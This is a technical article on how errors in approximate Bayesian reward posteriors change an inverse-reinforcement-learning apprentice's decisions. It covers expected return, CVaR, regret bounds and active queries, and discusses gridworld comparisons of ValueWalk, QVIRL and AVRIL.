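An apprentice that maximises expected return uses only the mean of the reward posterior, so an error in the spread cannot change its policy. An apprentice also needs the spread if it avoids risk, guarantees a bound on its regret or chooses what to ask the expert. Each of these tasks depends on a different part of the spread, so the same mean-field posterior can understate the relevant uncertainty for one task and overstate it for another.

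### Expected return depends only on the mean

For a policy $\pi$, let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of visits to state $s$, in which a visit after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$. These numbers depend on the policy and the rules of movement but not on the rewards. The return is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s) = d_\pi^\top R$$

On the detour in the nine-tile world, the apprentice reaches the goal after four moves, so the goal counts as 0.656 visits and contributes 6.56 to the return. Because the return is linear in the rewards, its average over the posterior is $d_\pi^\top m$, where $m$ is the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that planning for $m$ also minimises expected regret. The best achievable return under each reward function doesn't depend on the apprentice's policy, so it cancels when we compare the expected regrets of two policies.

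The theorem is stated for any norm of the regrets from different starting states, but its proof works only when the regrets are added up. Suppose two starting states each offer a red exit and a blue exit. Either both red exits are worth 1 and both blue ones 0, or the reverse, with equal probability. Every policy has the same expected return. But an apprentice that goes to red from one start and blue from the other always has a regret of 1 from one of them, while an apprentice that always goes to red has no regret half the time. Limiting the worst regret across starting states therefore requires information about how the rewards vary together.

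The theorem also assumes that the apprentice learns nothing more about the rewards while it acts. If it can stop and ask the expert, its plan should depend on how uncertain it is about them. Some apprentices plan for the most probable reward function, so their plans depend on the posterior's peak, which can be far from the mean when the posterior is skewed.

### What a wrong mean can cost

Let $m_p$ and $m_q$ be the mean rewards under the exact and approximate posteriors, and let $d_p$ and $d_q$ be the visits of the policies that are optimal for those means. The return lost by using the approximation is $(d_p - d_q)^\top m_p$. The apprentice's policy is at least as good as any other under $m_q$, so $(d_p - d_q)^\top m_q$ is at most zero. Subtracting it gives

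$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (d_p - d_q)^\top (m_p - m_q)$$

The bound does not depend on the posterior variances. A mean-field fit to a Gaussian posterior has the right mean, so a risk-neutral apprentice loses no expected reward by using it, even if the fit is too narrow. A Laplace fit to a skewed posterior is centered on the mode, which can differ from the mean, so the apprentice may lose expected reward by using it.

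Many errors in the mean are harmless too. Overestimating a tile's reward lowers the apprentice's return only if it leads the apprentice to visit the tile, and underestimating it does so only if it keeps the apprentice away. Errors on several tiles can also cancel. In the nine-tile world, an apprentice that planned for $R_2$ when the exact mean was $R_1$ would lose no return.

A much smaller error can change the route. Suppose the exact mean for the hazard is −1.8, the approximate mean is −1.6, and all the other means are right. The apprentice crosses the hazard for a return of 6.48, when the detour would have given 6.56. It loses 0.08, which is within the bound of 0.18. If the two policies are unknown, we know only that their visits differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ in total. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is then at most 20 times the largest error in any tile's mean, so the bound here would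 be 4.

### Decisions at the two exits

The earlier two-exit example shows how the same approximation can affect different decisions. The demonstrations measured the difference between the exits' rewards as 2, with variance 1. A third exit, as far away as the other two and with a known reward of −1, now gives the apprentice another option. The table compares the exact posterior with its mean-field fit. The figures are original calculations and ignore discounting.

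| Quantity | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $r_1$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% quantile of $r_1$ | −2.63 | −0.61 |
| Average of the worst 10% of $r_1$ | −2.87 | −0.72 |
| Probability that exit 2 is better than exit 1 | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Expected regret from choosing exit 1 over exit 2 | 0.010 | 0.048 |

A risk-neutral apprentice takes exit 1 under either posterior. An apprentice that ranks exits by their 5% quantile takes the sure −1 under the exact posterior, because exit 1 could be much worse. Under the mean-field fit it takes exit 1, whose 5% quantile is −0.61. Ranking the exits by CVaR, the average of the worst 10%, leads to the same choices.

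Suppose the apprentice asks the expert for help whenever the probability that exit 2 is better exceeds 5%. The mean-field fit is too wide for $r_1 - r_2$ and puts this probability above 5%, so the apprentice asks for help that it wouldn't request under the exact posterior. The same fit is too narrow for $r_1$, which makes the apprentice overconfident about exit 1's own reward.

### Avoiding risk

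An apprentice that avoids risk has to compare whole policies, and each policy's return combines the rewards of many tiles. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compute the policy with the best CVaR from $N$ sampled reward functions. When CVaR covers the worst 10%, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} \Big\{ \sigma - \frac{1}{0.1\,N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \sigma - d_\pi^\top R_i\big) \Big\}$$

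The best $\sigma$ is the 10% quantile of the return, so only samples with lower returns contribute to the sum. Because the return is linear in the visits, one linear program can find the visits and $\sigma$ together. Another parameter sets how heavily the apprentice weights CVaR relative to expected return. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should give CVaR more weight than a robot vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor.

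If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the CVaR of a policy is

$$d_\pi^\top m - 1.75 \sqrt{d_\pi^\top \Sigma\, d_\pi}$$

Correlations between tile rewards therefore matter as much as the variances of individual rewards. Suppose the learner reuses the two-exit posterior in a grid where neither tile ends the episode, and a route collects both rewards. Without discounting, the route's expected return is zero under both posteriors, but its CVaR is −7.4 under the exact posterior and −2.4 under the mean-field fit, which omits the positive correlation between the two rewards.

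The direction of the error depends on what the apprentice wants to protect. Brown and colleagues also describe a version that uses the apprentice's return minus that of a baseline policy, such as the expert's, so anything that changes both returns equally cancels. If the baseline goes to exit 2, the relevant quantity is $r_1 - r_2$, whose 5% quantile is 0.29 under the exact posterior and −0.31 under the mean-field fit. The mean-field fit now makes the apprentice more cautious than the exact posterior does, because it overstates the uncertainty about this difference.

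A quantile, often called value at risk, doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. In the earlier example of one tile's reward, 99% of the probability was in a standard normal peak and 1% was near −100. Missing the small peak changes the 5% quantile only from −1.75 to −1.64, but it changes the average of the worst 5%, the CVaR, from −21.7 to −2.1. Estimating CVaR therefore requires an accurate far tail, while a quantile requires accurate probabilities only near its own value. However, Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known in general.

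*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 version of the method for larger problems, accepts reward posteriors inferred from demonstrations, preferences or a hand-written proxy reward. Neither version can correct errors in the posterior it receives. The search may even worsen their effect, because it is more likely to choose a policy whose risk the approximation understates.

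### Guarantees and stopping rules

A learner can also use the posterior to decide whether its policy is safe to deploy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this by sampling reward functions, calculating the policy's regret under each one and taking a high quantile of the results. It fixes the total size of the reward weights, since rescaling the rewards could otherwise make regret arbitrarily large.

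The resulting bound accounts for the noise in a finite number of samples, but not for samples drawn from the wrong distribution. If the distribution is wrong, drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantile.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) turns the bound into a stopping rule. Its method, ActiveVaR, calculates the regret quantile from every possible starting state, requests a demonstration from the state where it is highest, and stops once the highest quantile falls below a threshold. If we consider only exits 1 and 2, the 95% quantile of the regret from choosing exit 1 is zero under the exact posterior, because exit 2 is better with a probability of only 2.6%. Under the mean-field fit, the quantile is 0.31. With a threshold of 0.2, the learner would stop under the exact posterior but keep requesting demonstrations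 under the mean-field fit. An approximation that understated the uncertainty about the difference between the exits would have the opposite effect and make the learner stop too early, which is more dangerous.

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. They use the immediate regret, which is the return lost by taking the apprentice's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If it is below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in every state, the total regret is below $\varepsilon$, because the discount factors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

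This guarantee has to hold in all states at once, so it depends on how often mistakes in different states occur together. Suppose each of 64 states has a 0.1% probability of a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one is 6.2%, which is too high for a guarantee at the 95% level. If they all occur under the same reward functions, the probability is 0.1%. An approximation can therefore have the right probability of a mistake in every state and still be wrong about whether the guarantee holds.

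Regret also depends on differences between Q-values in the same state, and these have a variance of

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1, Q_2)$$

The Q-values usually rise and fall together, so Bajgar and colleagues model their covariances explicitly in QVIRL. Ignoring a large positive covariance overstates the uncertainty about which action is best. AVRIL has only a single Q-function, so to use it for choosing queries in gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues had to sample from its reward distribution and solve the planning problem for each sample.

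### Choosing what to ask

A learner that picks queries by information gain requests the demonstration expected to reduce its uncertainty most, so its choice depends only on how the possible queries rank. If a Gaussian posterior gives a quantity a variance $v$, and a demonstration acts like a measurement of that quantity with noise variance 1, the expected gain is $\tfrac12 \log(1+v)$ nats. This increases with $v$, so multiplying all the variances by the same positive constant preserves the ranking, although getting some variances more wrong than others can change it.

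This example, also an original calculation, uses the two exits. Suppose the learner can ask the expert to choose between exits 1 and 2 or between exit 1 and the sure −1, and that each answer measures the difference between the two rewards with variance 1.

| Query | Expected gain, exact | Expected gain, mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 or exit 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Exit 1 or the sure −1 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

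Under the exact posterior, the learner asks about the sure alternative, but under the mean-field fit it repeats the comparison it has already seen. The answer doesn't correct the mistake, because in this example a mean-field fit always gives $r_1 - r_2$ twice the variance of $r_1$. The learner would therefore keep comparing the two exits forever, and the exact variance of $r_1$ would never fall below 4.5.

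The mean-field fit still leads to the wrong query when queries are chosen by their effect on return. For a risk-neutral apprentice, learning the exact difference between exit 1 and the sure −1 would raise return by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.01 for the difference between the two exits. The mean-field fit puts these gains at 0.007 and 0.048.

An active learner can do badly even with an exact posterior, so poor performance is not necessarily due to the approximation. One reason is that learning more about rewards doesn't always lead to better decisions. Bajgar and colleagues note that once the learner knows one action is worse than another, it may have no practical reason to find out how much worse. The rule for choosing queries can also be at fault. Under one rule they examined, the learner asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a state that the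 agent can never leave, all actions are equally good, so the expert's choice is completely unpredictable, and the learner can keep asking about that state without learning anything.

### What a small distance guarantees

A small distance between posteriors rules out some changes of decision but not others. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* shows that if a quantity changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the unknowns, its averages under the two posteriors differ by at most $L \cdot W_1$, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. For a policy's return, $L$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the approximation therefore changes any policy's expected return by at most $10\,W_1$, and using it to choose a policy loses at most $20\,W_1$ in expected return.

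Both limits are ten times as large for CVaR over the worst 10%, because the whole discrepancy between the posteriors may fall in the worst tenth. The error in a quantile has no such limit. Suppose a reward is −100 with probability 4.9% and 0 otherwise, and the approximation raises that probability to 5.1%. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.2, but the 5% quantile falls from 0 to −100.

These bounds use the distance between whole reward functions. Distances measured one tile at a time limit the loss in expected return, because they limit the error in each tile's mean, but they don't limit the loss in CVaR, because they ignore correlations. Even for expected return, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If QVIRL's average distance of 0.486 in the 2026 gridworlds applied to every tile, the limit on the loss would be 9.7, more than three times the standard deviation of a tile's reward.

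The total variation distance between two posteriors is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It therefore limits the error in the probability of statements such as "exit 2 is better" or "the regret is below $\varepsilon$". If an approximation gives a policy a 97% probability of acceptable regret and its total variation distance from the exact posterior is 0.02, the exact probability is at least 95%. The total variation figures for QVIRL and AVRIL come from comparing predicted actions, so they don't give this guarantee. Total variation limits errors in expected return only if the returns lie in a known range, since moving 1% of the probability to a low enough reward can lower the mean by any amount.

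A small KL divergence, in either direction, also limits errors in probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of up to about 7 percentage points. But a small divergence does not by itself limit errors in means or variances. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* constructs pairs of single-peaked distributions in which $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is below 0.9 but the means differ by arbitrarily many standard deviations of $p$. In another of its examples, $q$ is a standard normal and $p$ is a heavy-tailed $t$-distribution whose variance can grow without limit while the divergence stays below 0.12.

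Such errors can change even a risk-neutral decision. The tile with a 1% chance of a reward near −100 has a mean reward of about −1, but the approximation that misses the small peak has a mean of 0 and a $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ of only 0.01. If the alternative is a sure reward of −0.5, the apprentice should take the sure reward, but using the approximation it chooses the tile.

With a normal prior on the rewards, the error in the posterior mean can't be unlimited when the KL divergence is small. The probability of the demonstrations given the rewards is never above 1, so the posterior density is at most $1/p(D)$ times the prior density everywhere, which keeps the posterior's tails thin. This guarantee weakens as demonstrations accumulate, because $p(D)$ shrinks.

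### When the approximation determines the data

An approximation can do lasting damage if it influences which data the learner collects. The clearest theory comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a noisy reward. Thompson sampling draws a set of mean rewards from the posterior and chooses the arm with the highest mean. With the exact posterior and under standard conditions, the average regret per step falls towards zero. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether this still holds if the approximation stays within a fixed divergence of the posterior at every step.

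A small KL divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors does not in general guarantee good decisions, whichever direction it is measured in. An approximation with a $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ below 0.1 can make the learner choose the worse of two arms at least 9.5% of the time, for as long as the learner uses it. This can happen if the approximation moves a little probability to reward values that favour the worse arm, however much evidence there is against them.

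The learner may never try the better arm even when $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is small. Suppose the prior gives arm 2 a 90% probability of being better, arm 1 is in fact better, and rewards from arm 2 provide no information about the difference between the arms. An approximation that leaves out the possibility that arm 1 is better has a $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ of $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. The learner then always takes arm 2, so the exact probability that arm 2 is better stays at 90% and the divergence stays at 0.105. A mean-field fit that keeps only one of two explanations for the expert's behaviour could fail in the same way.

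Phan and colleagues found that when $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is bounded, a simple remedy is for the learner to pick an arm at random occasionally, for example with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. These picks are rare enough that the expected reward lost to them per step goes to zero, but frequent enough that the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm. The approximation must then concentrate there too, because $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ becomes very large if $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none. The remedy does not work when only $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ is bounded, because that divergence can stay bounded while $q$ keeps some probability on the wrong arm.

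Phan and colleagues also ran simulations with two arms, in which multiplying the exact posterior's standard deviations by either 0.3 or 4.5 increased regret over 100 steps. Random exploration helped when the posterior was too narrow but not when it was too wide. It also helped mean-field inference and a five-member ensemble in a problem with 50 arms. When they sampled from the exact posterior given the data these two methods had collected, regret was about as high as before. The problem was therefore mostly in the data already collected, which a better approximation could not fix later.

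The theorems describe what an approximation with a small divergence could do, but some such approximations work well. A bandit learner observes rewards directly, whereas an inverse reinforcement learner sees only the expert's choices. But the learner that keeps comparing the same two exits is stuck in a similar loop, which an occasional random query would break.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

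If only some errors matter, an approximation could be designed to avoid those errors and ignore the rest. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed measuring the quality of $q$ by the extra loss it causes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim p}\big[\ell(R, a_q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim p}\big[\ell(R, a_p)\big]$$

Using the approximate posterior $q$ instead of the exact posterior $p$ increases the expected loss by $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim p}[\ell(R,a_q) - \ell(R,a_p)]$, where $\ell(R,a)$ is the loss from decision $a$ when the true reward is $R$, and $a_p$ and $a_q$ are the best decisions under $p$ and $q$. If the loss is minus the return, this increase is the expected return lost by using the approximation. If the decision is to report a probability distribution over $R$ and the loss is minus the log density it assigns to the truth, the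 increase is $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$.

Their example is an operator who must decide whether to shut down a nuclear power plant. The posterior for the temperature has a large peak at a safe level and a small one near the level that causes a meltdown. A Gaussian fitted with $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ covers only the large peak. One fitted with $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ is wider but still puts too little probability on dangerous temperatures, and both lead to the wrong decision. A Gaussian fitted to the decision can match the posterior's shape poorly and still lead to the right decision, as long as it puts enough probability above the critical temperature.

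Minimising the extra loss directly would require the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. They choose the best decision under the current $q$, and then refit $q$ by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) + \frac{1}{M}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\ell(R, a)\big]$$

where $a$ is the current decision and $M$ is a constant. As $M$ grows, the method becomes ordinary variational inference. At moderate values, the extra term shifts $q$ towards cases in which the current decision does well, so the credible intervals of $q$ no longer describe what the learner should believe.

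They tested this on 100 simulated classification datasets, scoring each method by its extra loss on a scale from 0 for the exact posterior's decisions to 1 for the worst possible ones. When the loss from a false positive was 0.19 times the loss from a false negative and the test inputs resembled the training inputs, the calibrated method scored 0.0084 and an ordinary Laplace approximation 0.0099. Expectation propagation, which is designed to keep $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ small and does not take the decision into account, scored 0.0011. In these tests, a more accurate general approximation helped much more than calibrating a crude one. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) later combined expectation propagation with loss calibration.

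The main drawback is that the learner has to specify the decision before fitting the posterior. For a risk-neutral choice between the two exits, an approximation that puts all its probability on the mean rewards, 0.95 and −0.95, causes no extra loss. The same approximation would be useless to an apprentice that avoids risk or has to choose its next query. This limitation is serious in inverse reinforcement learning, where rewards are often inferred, instead of copying the expert's actions, in order to plan in new environments.

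*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to correct an approximate posterior's predictions after fitting, whichever inference method was used. A learner could then keep one general posterior and adjust its predictions for each decision as it arises.

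## Which posterior errors changed decisions in gridworld tests?

The largest loss in the published gridworld tests came from wrong mean rewards. On the 100 random grids where they had compared posteriors, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that an apprentice that planned using only AVRIL's mean reward did worse than random movement. Tests of risk-averse policies and active learning also involve the spread of the posterior, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the mean in those tests.

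### Returns on the 100 grids

Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies from each posterior. The mean policy has the highest expected return under that posterior, and the CVaR policy has the highest average return over the 10% of the posterior's reward functions on which it does worst. They scored every policy under the true reward and under the ValueWalk reference posterior. True returns are scaled in each grid so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100.

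| Policy | True return | Average return, reference posterior | CVaR, reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
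| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

The ± figures are standard errors across grids. All the policies faced the same grids, so standard errors for the paired differences would be more informative, but the paper does not give them. The comparisons below treat the rows as independent, so they are only a rough guide.

QVIRL's mean policy had a true return 4.6 points below ValueWalk's, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. When returns were averaged over the reference posterior, the gap was 5.7 points. This second gap measures only approximation error, because both policies are evaluated under the reference posterior. By the same measure, AVRIL's mean policy lost 106.7 points, which is the exact posterior's entire advantage over moving at random.

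### QVIRL and risk

Using QVIRL instead of ValueWalk lost more for a risk-averse apprentice than for one maximizing expected return. QVIRL's CVaR policy scored 49.7 on CVaR, 12.4 points below ValueWalk's 62.1, a difference of more than three standard errors. The loss was 16% of the gap between the random policy and the best one, compared with 5% for expected return.

QVIRL had this shortfall even though its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time. Coverage measures how often a single tile's reward falls inside its interval. CVaR depends on how low the return of a whole route can go, which is also affected by correlations between tiles' rewards and by long lower tails that a Gaussian lacks.

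Optimising CVaR raised the CVaR of QVIRL's apprentice only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the standard error, and lowered its average return over the reference posterior by 16.8. It had room to improve, since QVIRL's mean policy was 13.1 points below the safest policy found. ValueWalk's apprentice gained only 2.2 points, but its mean policy was already almost as safe as the safest policy found.

The gap between a policy's average return and its CVaR measures how much risk the policy takes. Switching to the CVaR policy narrowed this gap by 17.5 points for QVIRL's apprentice, from 57.4 to 39.9, but lowered its average return by 16.8. For ValueWalk's apprentice, the switch narrowed the gap by 6.6 and lowered average return by 4.4. QVIRL's apprentice was apparently avoiding some risks that were worth taking. A posterior that is too wide in places could cause this, and QVIRL's training objective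 does tend to widen the posterior.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less accurately than the mean. The table only partly supports this. QVIRL's mean policy, which ignores the tail, was already 10.9 points below ValueWalk's mean policy on CVaR. Errors in the mean can send the apprentice across risky tiles, and they also distort the CVaR it calculates for each policy. The 12.4-point shortfall could therefore come from the mean, the spread, the correlations or the missing skew.

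Some of it could also come from the scoring. If the same 5,000 samples were used both to choose ValueWalk's policies and to score every policy, ValueWalk had an advantage, because its optimiser could fit chance features of those samples. Choosing the policies on half of the samples and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage.

### Why AVRIL's means are to blame

AVRIL's reward distributions were far too narrow, but this did not cause its mean policy's poor returns. That policy depends only on the means of the distributions, so it would still have scored −22.2 if AVRIL had kept the same means and had exactly the right spread. The same single Q-function may have caused both the narrow distributions and the poor returns.

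Bajgar and colleagues describe AVRIL's means as biased towards the prior. A uniform bias towards the prior cannot explain a result no better than random movement. This argument and the calculations that follow are original, not published results. Suppose every mean were the same weighted average of the correct mean and the prior mean of −1. Any policy's return under the averaged rewards would then be the same weighted average of its returns under the correct and prior means. The best policy for the averaged rewards would therefore do at least as well under the correct means as the best policy for the prior means.

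Under the prior, every tile has an expected reward of −1, so the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, where the episode ends. This policy should do better than random movement. About 19% of tiles are exits, roughly half of them because their rewards are in the top tenth, so the average reward at an exit is about 1.5. The other tiles average about −1.6, and a random policy crosses more of them before it leaves. AVRIL must therefore have been wrong about which tiles were better, and a learner that ignored the demonstrations would probably have outperformed it.

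A small error on one tile can make a policy worse than random. Suppose AVRIL puts a tile's mean reward at 0.1 when its true reward is −1.6. The apprentice can stay on this tile forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated return for doing so is 1, but the true return is −16 if we ignore random slips. A random policy would soon leave the tile and reach an exit.

This would also explain why optimising CVaR raised AVRIL's true return in the table by 59 points and its average return over the reference posterior by 22, although Bajgar and colleagues write that it lowers the mean return for all methods. If the tile in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2, staying there forever has a CVaR of −2.5 under AVRIL's posterior, and a nearby exit may look better. Even a spread that is much too small can therefore stop the apprentice from relying on a slightly positive mean. AVRIL's CVaR policy also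 had a gap of only 13.1 between its average return and its CVaR, compared with 22.5 for random movement, as one would expect if the apprentice leaves quickly.

The score of −22.2 comes from planning with AVRIL's mean reward, whereas Chan and van der Schaar normally take the policy directly from AVRIL's Q-function. Given enough demonstrations, the Q-function policy matched the demonstrator on three control tasks. When they used hospital records to train a new policy on AVRIL's learned reward, it predicted doctors' decisions slightly less well than the Q-function policy did. The gridworld test therefore shows that AVRIL's mean reward is a poor basis for planning in these grids, which matters most to people who want to plan with the reward.

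### A distance that missed the loss

The total variation distance from the reference's predicted actions was similar for QVIRL (0.207) and AVRIL (0.250), but the true returns of their mean policies differed by 93 points.

Two posteriors can be close in total variation and still lead to different actions, because an apprentice usually takes the single best action. Suppose the reference predicts one of five actions with probability 0.28 and the others with 0.18 each, and the approximation gives the 0.28 to a different action. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but if each apprentice takes the most likely action under its posterior, the two never agree in that state. The distance also averages over states, whereas an apprentice that stays on a bad tile loses reward from the same mistake at every step.

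The Wasserstein-1 distance and coverage separated the two methods much more clearly. That is weak evidence that these measures predict returns, because with only two approximations to compare, any measure that ranks QVIRL above AVRIL looks successful. A better test would plot each distance against the return that the approximation lost on each of the 100 grids, to see which distance tracks the losses within one method. Bajgar and colleagues report only the averages, but their experiment produced the necessary data.

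### One unknown tile

The earlier small grid with one unknown tile isolates the effect of the posterior's spread. Moves never fail, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. The shortcut through the tile has a Q-value of 8.0 at the posterior mean and 2.7 at two standard deviations below it, compared with 5.2 for the detour.

These published values are enough to work out which posterior errors would change the decision. The apprentice reaches the unknown tile after one move, so each unit of the tile's reward changes the shortcut's value by 0.8. If we ignore the slight uncertainty about the other tiles, the fall of 5.3 implies that the tile has a posterior standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 3.3. An apprentice that subtracts $k$ standard deviations takes the shortcut if

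$$8.0 - 0.8\,k\,\sigma > 5.2$$

which means that $k\sigma$ must be below 3.5. For a risk-neutral apprentice, $k$ is zero and the spread is irrelevant. The posterior mean would have to be 3.5 too low, an error of about one standard deviation, before this apprentice wrongly took the detour.

| Standard deviations subtracted | Choice under the correct posterior | Error in the spread that changes it |
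|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortcut | None |
| 1 | Shortcut | More than 6% too wide |
| 2 | Detour | Less than 53% of the correct width |
| 3 | Detour | Less than 35% of the correct width |

A posterior that is slightly too wide can therefore change a mildly cautious apprentice's choice, while a very cautious apprentice chooses correctly unless the posterior is much too narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.2, similar to those AVRIL collapsed to on the nine-tile grid, all four apprentices would take the shortcut, but Bajgar and colleagues did not run AVRIL on this problem. QVIRL's posterior for the unknown tile was close to ValueWalk's, so the example shows only how a spread error could change a decision.

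Subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations from every tile works here because only one tile is uncertain. On a larger grid, it would penalize routes as if every reward were low at once. If a route crosses five tiles with independent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 3, subtracting two standard deviations per tile would lower the undiscounted return by 30. Two standard deviations of the return are only 13.4. CVaR avoids this because it uses the return of the whole route.

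### Separating the mean from the spread

On the 100 grids, an experiment could separate the causes by changing one feature of the reference posterior at a time. Let $R_i$ be the reference samples, let $m_p$ and $\Sigma_p$ be their mean and covariance, and let $m_q$ and $\Sigma_q$ be those of the approximation. The samples

$$R_i' = m_p + \Sigma_q^{1/2}\, \Sigma_p^{-1/2}\, (R_i - m_p)$$

keep the reference mean but have the approximation's spread and correlations. The reverse change is simpler, because it only moves the centre:

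$$R_i'' = R_i - m_p + m_q$$

For each altered set of samples, the researcher would find the CVaR policy and score it under the unaltered reference posterior.

| Altered posterior | Feature it tests |
|---|---|
| Reference samples moved to the approximation's mean | Mean |
| Each tile's deviations rescaled to the approximation's width | Spread of single tiles |
| Reference widths with the approximation's correlations | Correlations |
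| Gaussian with the reference mean and covariance | Skew and other features of shape |

In the existing results, the reference scores 62.1 and QVIRL scores 49.7. If moving the mean alone lowered the score to about 50, better tails would not help QVIRL much. If changing the widths or the correlations lowered it that far, the mean would be accurate enough and the covariance would need work. The separate effects may not add up to the full 12.4-point difference, because one error can hide or magnify another, so the researcher should also test the changes in pairs.

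The mean stays the same in the second and third rows of the table, so the mean policy should too. If its return changed, the code would contain a mistake. The experiment needs no new MCMC runs, only new policies for existing samples.

Giving the reference samples AVRIL's narrow spread while keeping their correct means would show how much damage the narrow spread does by itself. The resulting learner's only error would be overconfidence, which may be what people have in mind when they read AVRIL's results. Nobody has reported how such a learner behaves on these grids.

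### Choosing demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues also tested learners that could request demonstrations from starting states they chose. Each learner began with one trajectory and could request up to 30 more, each at most five steps long. QVIRL performed nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL did significantly worse and stopped improving after about ten requests.

All three learners chose their queries with Reward-EIG, a rule that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2025. It picks the starting state $s_0$ whose demonstration $\tau$ should provide the most information about the reward:

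$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,\, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0, D)\big]$$

To estimate this, the learner draws reward functions from its posterior and simulates the expert's trajectory under each one. It then compares each trajectory's probability under the reward function that generated it with its average probability across all the sampled functions. A query has a high value when plausible reward functions lead to different behaviour.

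If the posterior has collapsed, so that all the sampled reward functions are nearly the same, the two probabilities are nearly equal and every query looks worthless. The choice of query then depends on small differences between the estimates, which may be noise.

A partial collapse can be just as harmful. Suppose that in state A the exact posterior is split evenly between reward functions that make the expert go left 90% of the time and others that make it go left 10% of the time. In state B, the split is between 60% and 40%. Observing one action gives 0.37 nats of information on average in A and 0.02 in B. If the approximation has collapsed to a single prediction in A but not in B, the learner queries B. It would need at least 18 answers from B to learn as much as from one answer in A.

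New demonstrations may not correct AVRIL's mistake, because the width of its reward distributions does not depend directly on the amount of evidence. A tile's reward can therefore look as uncertain after many demonstrations as it did before, and the learner may keep querying that tile. Bajgar and colleagues give a similar explanation, that AVRIL's uncertainty does not update enough to support informative queries.

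They had already tried AVRIL for active learning and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, according to an appendix in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 paper repeats the remark, but neither paper gives figures, so the 2026 comparison is the first published test.

The query rule can also fail, even with an exact posterior. In one example from the 2025 paper, both actions in the first state lead to a second state, but one gives a reward of 2 and the other −2. In the second state, the rewards are 10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which action gives which reward in either state. ActiveVaR, which asks about the state with the highest plausible regret, picks the first state when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because a mistake there could be followed by a mistake in the second. An answer about the first state lowers the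 expected regret, averaged over the two starting states, only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer about the second would lower it to 1.

A faulty rule for choosing queries can also produce a stall like AVRIL's. In the 2024 experiments, a learner with MCMC samples queried the states whose Q-values were most uncertain. On a structured grid, it did better than random querying at first but later did worse, because it kept querying states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce. In the 2026 test, however, all three learners used the same rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why only AVRIL stalled.

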